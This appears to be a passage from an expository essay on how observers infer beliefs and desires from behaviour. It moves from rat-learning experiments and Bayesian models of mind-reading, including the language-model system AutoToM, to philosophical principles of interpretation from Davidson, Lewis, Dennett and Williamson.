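Philip Jensen tested which explanation was right. In the first of three studies, some rats explored the test maze for six hours over two days while others stayed in a smaller one. The explorers did better once there was food in the test maze. In the second study, Jensen blocked off the blind alleys during exploration, and the explorers had no advantage afterwards, even though they had been along the correct path. In the third, the maze had no blind alleys at all, and exploring it didn't help. Jensen concluded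 that rats in such experiments mainly learn to avoid blind alleys. The second study is fairly good evidence for this, but the third is weaker because the open maze offered so many routes to the food that the explorers had less to gain from knowing the maze.

Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised them for teaching that these experiments proved reward unnecessary for learning, and that only a "cognitive map" could explain the results. An unrewarded rat still gets out of the maze when it reaches the end, which may be a reward in itself. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of attempts to repeat Tolman's best-known experiment offered as evidence that rats use such maps to take shortcuts, and found that it replicates poorly.

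A rat could know where its turns lead without having a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models latent learning with a record of which places the animal tends to visit after which others. Let *M*(*s*, *s*′) be how often the rat can expect to visit place *s*′ after being at *s*, with later visits counting for less, and let *R*(*s*′) be the reward at *s*′. Then:

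value of *s* = the sum, over all places *s*′, of *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′)

When food appears in the goal box, *R* changes for that place only, and this immediately raises the value of every place from which the rat tends to reach the box. The rat doesn't have to relearn the way. But *M* depends on how the rat wandered before the food appeared, which fits older evidence that how rats explore beforehand affects how quickly they learn once there is a reward.

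Blodgett, Tolman and Honzik taught their rats that the maze contained food. They didn't change what the rats wanted, since the rats were hungry all along. This doesn't undermine the experiments, which tested whether the rats knew the way. To change only what the rats want, researchers can let well-fed rats run through a maze that contains food and then make them hungry. Philip Jensen wrote that experiments of this kind had produced highly contradictory results.

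### Making a rat dislike the food it works for

Later researchers had more success by changing how much a rat wants a particular food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had earned and others averse to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that researchers created these aversions by letting rats eat the food and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill.

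Finally, Adams and Dickinson gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food.

No food arrived during the test, so the rats had no chance to learn that pressing now had a nasty result, which might have been enough to make them stop. If their training had merely connected the sight of the lever with pressing, they should have pressed as much as before, since the illness had nothing to do with the lever. The difference between the groups therefore suggests that the rats had learned which food the lever produced. The difference can't be a general effect of having been ill, because both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

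The same test can miss knowledge that a rat has. In 1982 Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the food unpleasant. Only the rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less. The usual explanation is that the others were pressing out of habit. They may still have known what the lever did, just as a distracted person may set out for a friend's old address despite knowing that the friend has moved.

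Long training does not always have this effect. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules in which food depended on the number of presses. The rats' sensitivity to the value of the food seemed to grow with training. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), however, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats when no pellets came. They pressed less once the pellets arrived, so the aversion was real, but the test without pellets could not show whether they were acting from habit or had never learned which food to expect.

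A rat may also fail to realise that its own tastes have changed. Balleine and Dickinson found in earlier experiments that rats made ill once after drinking sucrose pressed less for it only if they tasted it again before the test. They argued that a rat has to taste the sucrose again to discover that it now finds it disgusting. But Robert Rescorla later found that rats worked less for a food after a single illness even if they had not tasted it again.

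Balleine and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by how close an action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After one session in which this earned sucrose, half of the rats were immediately given an injection that made them ill. The others got it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again before the test reduced the first action too.

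Someone who watched only the rats' first action would have concluded that they did not know what it led to, or did not mind getting sucrose. Their second action and their response to tasting sucrose again suggest otherwise. A drop in pressing is therefore much better evidence that a rat knows what pressing leads to than continued pressing is that it doesn't.

### The lever that predicted salt

Whereas an aversion makes an animal stop wanting something, Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made rats want something they had always found disgusting. They put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then delivered a salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, directly into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a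 third was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press the levers to get either solution.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium. None of the rats had been short of sodium before. The next day the rats saw the levers again, at first without any salt or sugar.

| Lever | Normal state | First test when short of sodium |
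|---|---|---|
| Predicts salt | Turned away, sometimes pressing against the far wall | Approached, sniffed and nibbled it |
| Predicts sugar | Approached and nibbled it | The same |
| Predicts nothing | Almost never approached it | The same |

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. When their sodium levels returned to normal several days later, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though the rats had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

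Russell used two men to show that the same belief can lead to opposite conduct, but in this experiment each rat showed both kinds of conduct. It had learned to associate the lever with salt, and it approached the lever when it needed salt and avoided it when it didn't.

The researchers also knew which way the rats' desire had changed without having to infer it from how the rats treated the lever. Later that day they put the strong solution into the rats' mouths again. The rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, about 40 times as often as before. A rat does not need to know anything about levers to react this way. With free access to a weaker salt solution overnight, the rats drank an average of 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml normally.

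### Whether the lever merely became attractive

Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that the shortage of sodium directly changed how attractive the lever was, not that the rats worked out how to get salt. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, traces this idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that a signal for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract, and Toates added that this power depends on the animal's bodily state. The smell of food, for instance, is more tempting to someone who is hungry.

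Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put this into a formula. If we leave out rewards that come later, the version that Robinson and Berridge use is:

attraction of the lever = its learned value + log *κ*

Here *κ* represents the effect of the animal's current state. In its normal state *κ* is 1 and log *κ* is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −2 stays repulsive. If a shortage of sodium raises *κ* to 20, log *κ* (the natural logarithm) is about 3, and the lever's attraction becomes about +1. The rat does not have to reason about salt, or even relearn the lever's value.

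But the change in *κ* can't apply to everything the rat sees. If it did, the lever that predicted nothing, which had a learned value of about 0, would have gone up to +3 and become more attractive than the salt lever. The rats continued to ignore it. So the increase must apply only to signals for salt, and the rat must have stored some information about which lever signaled salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say the effect requires a memory of the salty taste itself, separate from any memory of how unpleasant it was.

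So even on the rival explanation, the rat has learned something that it can combine with a new desire. It is less clear that the rat *believes* salt is coming. The lever might only have reminded the rats of salt, as a photograph of a meal can make people hungry without their expecting to be fed. Over 80% of the rats made the facial movements of enjoyment towards the end of the salt lever's appearance, when salt would normally have been about to arrive. This suggests that they expected it, although thinking about a food can also make people's mouths water.

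The experiment also gives little evidence that the rats were using what they had learned in order to get salt, since nibbling the lever had never produced any. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats short of sodium did not change what they did to obtain salt until they had tasted it again, though in others they immediately pressed more on a lever associated with salt. In the wild, an animal simply drawn to signals for salt will often find some. Elephants in Kenya, for example, reportedly follow the smell of smoke from a volcano back to rocks that contain salt.

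An experimenter could test the two explanations by delivering salt only when the rat stays away from the lever. A rat that understood the arrangement and could control itself would stay away. A rat that approached anyway might not understand, or it might lack self-control, like a person who scratches a rash despite knowing that scratching makes it worse.

The salt experiment is therefore good evidence that rats can keep what they learn about a signal separate from what they want. The lever-pressing experiments are better evidence that rats know what their own actions produce, because in those experiments the food depended on what the rats did.

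### Changing the desire without teaching the fact

The method requires changing what the agent wants without teaching it the fact being tested. For example, a host might want to know whether a guest has noticed where the drinking water is. He can serve her something salty and see where she goes. If he tells her that the water is in the fridge, her going there won't show whether she had already noticed.

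The agent may still learn other things. Tasting sucrose again taught Balleine's rats that they disliked it, but not that the lever produced it. The guest may learn from the salty food that the host is a bad cook. The host must also be reasonably sure that the guest became thirsty. If she stays in her chair, she may not know where the water is, or she may be too polite to get up.

Suitable changes are hard to find. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) says that salt is, as far as its authors know, the only food that can work as either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. It is easier to make an animal stop wanting something than to make it want what it used to avoid. The usual way to change a person's desire is to give them a reason, which normally contains information. If a doctor tries to restore a man's wish to live by telling him that his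 illness is curable, the man may also wonder whether the powder in the jar is the cure.

Even a successful experiment shows only what the animal believes. When Adams and Dickinson tested their rats, the lever no longer produced food. The rats that avoided it were acting on a belief that was true during training but was now false, and their behavior could not have shown that the experimenters had switched off the supply.

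## Estimating belief and desire together

Experimenters can make a rat want salt, but few onlookers can change what a man wants, and many can't find out what he wants. An onlooker can still list the combinations of belief and desire the man might have and work out how probable each one is. Psychologists call this joint inference because the onlooker estimates both belief and desire from the same behavior, without assuming either.

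The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let *b* be a belief, *d* a desire and *c* the man's conduct:

P(*b*, *d* | *c*) = P(*c* | *b*, *d*) × P(*b*, *d*) / P(*c*)

The prior, P(*b*, *d*), is how probable the onlooker considers the pair before seeing what the man does. The likelihood, P(*c* | *b*, *d*), is how probable the man's conduct would be if he had that belief and that desire. The onlooker multiplies the two for every pair, then divides each product by the sum of all the products, P(*c*), so that the final probabilities add up to 1.

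### The arsenic case in numbers

Suppose the onlooker thinks there is a 50% chance that the man believes arsenic is a poison and a 50% chance that he believes it is a medicine, whatever the man wants. The onlooker also thinks there is a 95% chance that the man wants to live. The man always does what he believes will serve his aim, and he leaves the powder alone.

| What he wants | What he believes arsenic to be | Prior | Likelihood of avoiding it | Probability afterwards |
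|---|---|---|---|---|
| To live | A poison | 0.475 | 1 | 0.95 |
| To live | A medicine | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| To die | A poison | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| To die | A medicine | 0.025 | 1 | 0.05 |

The chance that he believes arsenic is a poison has risen from 0.5 to 0.95. It would have stayed at 0.5 if the onlooker had thought him equally likely to want to live or to die, and it would have fallen to 0.05 if the onlooker had thought there was only a 0.05 chance that he wanted to live. The same act can therefore be strong evidence for a belief, no evidence at all, or strong evidence for the opposite belief, depending on what the onlooker thinks the agent wants.

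Even when the chance stays at 0.5, the onlooker has learned how the man's belief and desire are related. Before the man acted, finding out what he wanted would have revealed nothing about his belief. Now, if a friend reports that the man wants to live, the onlooker can conclude that he thinks arsenic is a poison.

Sometimes the man does something the onlooker didn't expect. Suppose the onlooker is 99% sure that the man, a pharmacist, thinks arsenic is a poison, and 95% sure that he wants to die. If the man leaves the arsenic alone, the chance that he wants to live rises from 5% to 84%, while the chance that he thinks arsenic is a poison falls only from 99% to 84%. The onlooker revises his estimate of the desire more because he was less certain of it.

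People also act against their aims by accident. If the man in the table did so one time in ten, seeing him avoid arsenic once would raise the chance that he believes it is a poison to 0.86 instead of 0.95. Seeing him avoid it a second time would raise the chance to 0.94. Further repetition would bring it closer to 0.95 but never above, because repetition can rule out a lapse but can't show whether he wants to live or die.

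### The student and the food trucks

An onlooker can learn more by watching someone who finds something out along the way. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, which has only two parking spaces for them. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

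People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears. His walking past the Korean truck suggested that he hoped for something better, and his turning back suggested that the Lebanese truck wasn't what he had hoped for.

Baker and colleagues built a computer model of this inference. Let *w* be the situation, *s* what the student sees, *b*₀ and *b*₁ his beliefs before and after seeing it, *d* his desires and *a* his next action. For a single step, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

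P(*b*₀, *b*₁, *d*, *s*, *w* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*₁, *d*) × P(*b*₁ | *s*, *b*₀) × P(*s* | *w*) × P(*b*₀, *d*, *w*)

The last term is the prior. The other three make up the likelihood and cover what he would do given his beliefs and desires, how he would update his beliefs after seeing something, and what he could see from where he stood. Each step takes a little effort. He usually takes the best action, and the worse an action is, the less often he takes it.

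Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. The researchers correlated the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with people's ratings, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
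|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows which trucks are there | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules about his direction of movement, without mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When the researchers averaged the scenes within seven basic types, the full model's correlations rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

A model in which the student can't be mistaken naturally fails to predict what people say about his beliefs. But it is also worse than the full model at predicting what they say about his desires, which is good evidence that people estimate the two together. The rules about movement are harder to reconcile with this view, because they predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues point out that these predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each, and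 that they had to fit the rules separately to each experiment. Still, the first experiment alone doesn't show that people need anything as elaborate as the full model to infer beliefs.

People could make a joint inference in steps, without considering every pair of beliefs and desires at once. They could first assume that the student had no particular expectation, infer his tastes from his whole path, and then use those tastes to infer what he had expected.

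The high correlations show that the model's inferences match people's judgments. They don't show whether those judgments are correct, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs to check them against. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act more rationally than others actually do.

An observer can also use an agent's actions to learn about the world. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food carts the student preferred but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to infer the carts' locations from his path. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for predictions from rules about movement.

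Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, give another example of the same inference. In their example, the United States doesn't know how well its anthrax vaccine works, but Iraq may have tested it. If Iraq buys anthrax to attack American troops, it has probably found that the vaccine is ineffective. This inference depends on knowing what Iraq wants and assuming that it has seen the evidence. When an observer is unsure of an agent's preferences, Milch and Koller include them in the calculation as another unknown.

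### Agents who give in to temptation

The student with the food trucks may be mistaken, but he plans sensibly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) also covers agents whose plans change as a temptation gets closer. In its model, a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its value, where a larger *k* means more impatience. If each step is a day and *k* = 1, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30.

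In one scene, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café, although there is a shorter route past a doughnut shop. The agent may know that doughnuts tempt it and be avoiding them. But the long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, so the agent may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

The estimates of belief and desire again depend on each other. An agent that was confident the noodle shop was open would be most likely to take this route if it liked noodles a lot. If the agent knew the shop was closed, how much it liked noodles would make no difference to its route.

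Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words and sorted the answers into types. The same three types scored highest for the people and for the model. In both cases, a false belief or a simple preference scored higher than an attempt to avoid temptation.

Fifty people then saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 0.59 probability that the agent really preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought it did. A model that ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts, since the agent had chosen them more often. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, the people's answers are hardly distinguishable from an even split, but they suggest that many people don't judge preferences just by counting choices.

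The model can recover a preference only because Evans and colleagues chose which faults an agent might have, and they didn't include an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants. Its success therefore doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that any goal fits any behavior if an observer knows nothing about how the agent reasons.

### Children and the sick kitten

To judge a likelihood, an onlooker has to work out what someone with a particular belief and desire would do. This is surprisingly difficult when the belief is false and the desire is to avoid something, as in Russell's example.

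In a standard false-belief task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and a child has to say where the owner will look for it. Children begin to answer correctly at about age four. In a 1998 experiment, four-year-olds who had passed this test heard about Renee, who has a piece of fish and two boxes. One box has a sick kitten in it, and Renee doesn't want to put the fish there because eating it would make the kitten worse. While she is away, the kitten crawls into the other box. Renee still thinks the kitten is in the first box, so she will put the fish in the second, where the kitten now is.

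Only 6 of 16 children predicted this. When Renee saw the kitten move, 15 of 16 children answered correctly, so her wish was not hard to understand by itself. Her false belief was not hard to understand either, since all the children who got the prediction wrong had just said correctly where she thought the kitten was. If the two difficulties had simply added up, about 17% of the children would have failed, but 62% did. In a 1995 study by Kimberly Cassidy, a fifth of adults also made mistakes on such predictions.

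Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) later examined two explanations. In both, a child starts from where the kitten really is and assumes that people go towards things. The child has to switch to the other box if the person has a false belief, and also if the person wants to avoid something. If both apply, the child has to make the two switches cancel out on one explanation, while on the other the child makes them in turn and so has to return to a box he or she has just rejected.

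The experiment also included a "Mixed-Up Man", who always does the opposite of what he wants. Nine of 16 children correctly predicted where he would look for his jumping bean when he knew where it was, but only one did when he was mistaken about its location.

These children predicted behavior from belief and desire, while an onlooker usually has to infer belief and desire from behavior. But an onlooker who can't make the prediction will presumably also misread the behavior. Anyone who saw only Renee's choice of box would think that she knew where the kitten was and wanted to feed it.

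### Automating the inference

The researchers who built these models had to list the possible beliefs and desires themselves. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list them. "ToM" stands for "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to understand other people's mental states.

AutoToM answers questions about stories. A language model picks out what the characters do and say, proposes a few hypotheses about what they see, believe and want, and estimates the likelihoods. The system then combines these likelihoods using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another unknown, such as the character's goal, or considers an earlier event. Each unknown carries a small penalty, so that the system doesn't add more than it needs.

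In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM first modelled only what had happened to the roses, what Kavya might have seen and what she might believe, and gave a probability of 0.5 that she thought they were fresh. After it added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rose to 0.97. If she had wanted to spoil the bouquet, the same action would have been evidence that she believed the roses were damaged.

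On five sets of such questions, AutoToM averaged 81% correct. GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63% when it answered directly, so the improvement came from the method. But many of the questions are easier than Russell's. One asks what Mark believes if he "has been trying to get a salmon" and is about to open the microwave, so his goal is given and only his belief has to be inferred.

Zhang and colleagues instructed the language model to treat an action as very unlikely if it doesn't fit the character's beliefs, except when the character wants to hinder someone. In that case, an action is likely *only* if it differs from the character's beliefs. Similarly, the model should treat a helper's statement as likely if it reflects what the helper believes, and a hinderer's statement as likely if it doesn't reflect what the hinderer believes.

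The rule for speech works well for simple lies. If a milk bottle must be in the fridge or the cupboard and a hinderer says "fridge", the hinderer probably believes the bottle is in the cupboard. With five possible places, the lie excludes only one, while a helper's answer would identify the right one. The rule also fails if the hinderer expects the listener to suspect a lie, because telling the truth may then be the best way to mislead.

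The rule for actions is worse. A man who wants to stop his flatmate from finding a salmon may hide it somewhere else, and to do that he must first go to where he believes it is. He acts on his beliefs just as a helpful person does. It would be better to estimate what each action would achieve if the agent's beliefs were true, and whether the agent wants that result. This would reverse the usual inference for a liar but not for the man who hides the salmon.

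### Where the estimates go wrong

Bayes' rule doesn't supply the priors. If an onlooker sees a man who is tired of life avoid arsenic, and gives him a 95% chance of wanting to live, the onlooker will be 95% sure that the man thinks arsenic is a poison, and will be wrong. Watching him for longer won't correct the mistake or distinguish between rival explanations with rescaled utilities.

The calculation also divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, even if the true one is missing. Suppose the onlooker adds the possibility that the man has no view about arsenic and would leave it alone whatever he wanted. Let the priors be 0.4 for poison, 0.4 for medicine and 0.2 for no view, with a 95% chance that he wants to live. After he leaves the powder alone, the chance that he thinks it is a poison is 0.63, compared with 0.95 if the onlooker had left out the third possibility.

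Such omissions are easy to make. The student may have walked round the building because he was curious about which trucks had come, but the model did not represent curiosity as a separate desire. A person who wants coffee with milk may not want either alone, so a list that contains only "wants coffee" and "wants milk" will misrepresent him. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or fails to identify a mental state as relevant.

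Another mistake is to assume that belief and desire are unrelated before the man acts. Suppose half of the people an onlooker meets want to die, and 90% of them think arsenic is a poison, because they have read about it. Only 50% of the others think so, which makes 70% overall. If the onlooker treats belief and desire as independent, seeing a man avoid the powder leaves the probability that he thinks it is a poison at 70%. Accounting for the connection raises it to 83%, because most of those who wanted to die would have taken the powder. Bayes' rule can handle this connection only if the onlooker includes it in the priors.

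Desires may also influence beliefs directly. In *So Good It Has to Be True*, Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman asked people about Josh, who would win or lose a dollar depending on where a marble landed. A spinning wheel set the stakes, because a bet Josh chose himself would have been evidence of what he already believed. People expected him to overestimate his chance of winning and underestimate his chance of losing. But when other participants played the game, the stakes had no detectable effect on their estimates. People may therefore be wrong about how belief and desire are connected, at least in games like this one.

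This expectation affects what people learn from others. In a second experiment, people learned more from a knowledgeable student's bet on a football team if the student wanted that team to lose. This makes sense if wishful thinking is common, since a fan may bet on his own team just out of hope. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that liars exploit the same expectation by telling people what they want to hear.

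A desire may also change when the agent learns something. The student might have wanted Lebanese food until he saw the prices on the truck, and then gone back for Korean. Baker and colleagues assumed that his desires stayed the same throughout the walk, so their model would probably infer that he had been hoping for Mexican food.

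## Principles for choosing an interpretation

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise an opinion about what a man believes and wants, but not which opinion to start from. Philosophers have proposed several principles for choosing between interpretations that fit the same conduct. Some philosophers offer their principle only as a guide, which may be useful even if it is wrong about one man in twenty. Others hold that the principle is part of what makes it true that a man believes something, in which case it must hold without exception.

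### Assuming that people are mostly right

The American philosopher Donald Davidson approached the problem through language. To find out what a stranger's sentence means, an interpreter needs to know what the stranger believes, but the stranger's sentences are the main evidence for that. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that Davidson hoped to escape this circle by "holding one factor steady while the other is studied". The interpreter assumes that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and works out the meanings from there. Davidson thought that nobody could interpret anyone without this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

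Davidson extended charity to desires. In a remark Lewis quotes in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he said that interpreters try to find a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Interpreters have to use their own judgment of what is true and good. Lewis thought this was no objection, since nobody could do better by relying on opinions they don't hold.

An onlooker who thinks that arsenic is a poison and that life is worth living can score Russell's four cases like this:

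| What the man does | What he wants | What he believes arsenic to be | Right about arsenic? | Wants something good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids it | To live | A poison | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids it | To die | A medicine | No | No |
| Takes it | To live | A medicine | No | Yes |
| Takes it | To die | A poison | Yes | No |

If the man takes the arsenic, charity doesn't settle how to interpret him, because the onlooker must conclude either that he is mistaken about arsenic or that he wants to die. If he avoids it, charity clearly favors the reading that he knows it is poison and wants to live, since this gives him both a true belief and a reasonable desire. But that reading is wrong in Russell's example, where the man avoids arsenic because he wants to die and thinks it is a medicine.

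### Allowing for evidence and upbringing

Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, but nothing about his mind. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He wasn't describing a way for ordinary people to find this out.

David Lewis proposed six principles for interpreting a person he calls Karl. Three mostly concern Karl's language, and a fourth says that his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The other two matter most for the arsenic case. Rationalization says that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actions have the highest expected utility. An improved version of charity says that Karl should believe what the interpreter would have believed with Karl's evidence and training, including any mistakes the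 interpreter would have made. Karl's desires should come from roughly the same basic values as the interpreter's, combined with Karl's own beliefs.

This version can give the right answer about Russell's man. Somebody told him that arsenic was a good medicine, and most people would have believed it. Since he doesn't take it, he must not want to get well. His values needn't be strange, because an interpreter who dislikes misery might also want to die if he expected only misery. But an onlooker who never heard the conversation about arsenic would still misinterpret him.

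A false upbringing can also mislead an interpreter who knows about it. Suppose a woman's parents and teachers all told her that arsenic was a medicine, but she privately decided that they were wrong and avoids it because she wants to live. An interpreter can read her correctly only by supposing that she rejected what nearly everyone in her position would have believed. If he supposes that she accepted it, he has to attribute to her an unusual wish to die. Lewis's charity counts against the first reading for its unusual belief and against the second for its unusual desire, and it doesn't settle which matters more. Lewis allowed that people's training can change how they reason, so he asked only for an approximate match.

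What someone would do in other circumstances can distinguish the two readings. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that Lewis's mature theory requires an interpretation to fit what someone would do after receiving other evidence, as well as what they actually do. For example, someone may be afraid of clowns without ever meeting one to run away from. If a chemist they trusted told them that arsenic was deadly, the woman would go on avoiding it, but Russell's man would take it.

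An interpreter could explain this difference away by supposing that the woman treats warnings as reassurance, but charity counts heavily against that because it would give her a very strange way of learning from evidence. Charity is less useful against small adjustments. A man who is 90% sure that a powder is poison makes the same choices as one who is 88% sure, provided that the second man places about 23% more value on everything, relative to the first, if the powder is poison than if it is medicine. That is odd, but much less odd than the 81-fold difference that would be needed if the second man were only 10% sure.

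### Choosing the reading that predicts best

In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a strategy he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves its goals. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail really has beliefs, namely those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

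An observer using Dennett's strategy would first assume, wrongly, that Russell's man wants to live. Dennett's list of basic human desires begins with survival, and he says that an observer needs a special story before attributing "bizarre and detrimental" ones. But the observer has to keep making predictions. A man who wants to live will probably call a doctor when he is ill and get out of the way of a runaway horse. If Russell's man repeatedly does neither, these predictions will fail, and his weariness of life will supply the special story.

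The man's false belief about arsenic also needs an explanation. Dennett thought that false beliefs arise from true ones. The man correctly believes that somebody told him arsenic was a medicine, and perhaps also that this person was clever and honest. The same explanation works for someone whose whole village was wrong about arsenic.

Dennett also explained what is wrong with interpretations that fit any behaviour. He considered a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everybody already knew it would, and somebody chose the belief and desire afterwards to match. The same objection applies to saying that a man wants, at each moment, to make exactly the movement he makes.

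The interpretation that the man wants to die but always does what serves that aim worst is harder to reject, because it predicts his conduct as well as the sensible one does. Dennett could reject it only because his strategy starts by assuming that agents are rational. Predictive success doesn't justify that assumption here, since both interpretations predict equally well.

Unusual aims are a problem for any principle that relies on what people normally want. In a later article quoted by Elliott, Lewis wrote that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. But some people do crave earth, a condition called pica. The problem is less serious on Elliott's account of Lewis, because the interpreter first looks for readings that fit how the person's mental states work, and uses assumptions about reasonable desires mainly to break ties. If a woman eats mud even after learning that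 it does her no good, a craving may be the only explanation that fits. If she stops after a week, it may be impossible to tell whether she craved it or thought it would settle her stomach. The tie-breaker will then favour the second explanation, which is reasonable but could be wrong.

### Choosing the reading on which the agent knows most

Williamson thinks knowledge is more basic than belief, and he would accordingly replace truth with knowledge in the principle of charity. *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) retells his main example. Emanuel is wrongly confident that he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at a stranger called Celia and comes to believe a whole life story about her, in thoughts of the form "she is so-and-so". None of it is true of Celia, but all of it happens to be true of Elsie, whom he has never heard of.

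An interpreter who tried to make as many of Emanuel's beliefs true as possible would conclude that he was thinking about Elsie, which is absurd. Williamson points out that his beliefs about Elsie would be true only by luck, so they wouldn't be knowledge. Emanuel does know that Celia is standing in front of him, so the correct interpretation is the one on which he knows the most.

Counting knowledge instead of true beliefs removes charity's bad reason for misjudging Russell's man. If he believed that arsenic was a poison, he would be right, but he would hardly *know* it, since the only thing he has heard on the subject suggests the opposite. He doesn't know that arsenic is a medicine either, because it isn't one, so he knows nothing about arsenic on either reading.

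Siantonas's *Knowledge and Content* (2023) proposes choosing the interpretation on which people are best *disposed* to know things. A traveller who follows the timetable boards will usually learn more about the trains than one who eavesdrops on the staff, even though the boards are sometimes wrong. Similarly, people who believe what they hear about medicines will probably learn more than people who believe the opposite. This suggests that Russell's man believed what he was told. If so, his avoidance shows that he wants to die.

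McGlynn objects to Williamson's principle with a case in which someone thinks about a person without knowing anything relevant about her. Jane is in a drug trial and seems to see several people in her cubicle, though only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane looks at Helen and thinks, correctly, "She is freckled." McGlynn argues that Jane doesn't know Helen is freckled, because she knows the drug causes hallucinations and could easily have been looking at one. But she is clearly thinking about Helen. McGlynn thinks this is because Helen caused her thoughts, and that the same explanation works for Emanuel and Celia.

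Williamson could reply that, in more normal conditions, looking at someone is a way of gaining knowledge about them. McGlynn has no counterexample to this weaker claim, but doubts that it gives knowledge an important role. It is also hard to see why it matters whether Russell's man could have gained knowledge from his informant. He believes arsenic is a medicine because somebody told him so and he accepted it.

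### People who want to be misread

Suppose a nephew gives his rich aunt arsenic, a white powder, and tells her it is a good medicine. She dies, and he sends flowers to her funeral. An onlooker who applies the principle of charity could still conclude either that he meant well and mistook the arsenic for medicine, or that he knew it was poison and meant to kill her.

Under Lewis's principle, people's beliefs normally show in their speech, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. He described a method for applying it in which the interpreter makes a charitable first guess, discounts any statements the nephew would have a reason to fake if that guess were right, then revises the guess and repeats the process. He preferred, however, to treat speech as more conduct and explain it together with everything else the nephew does.

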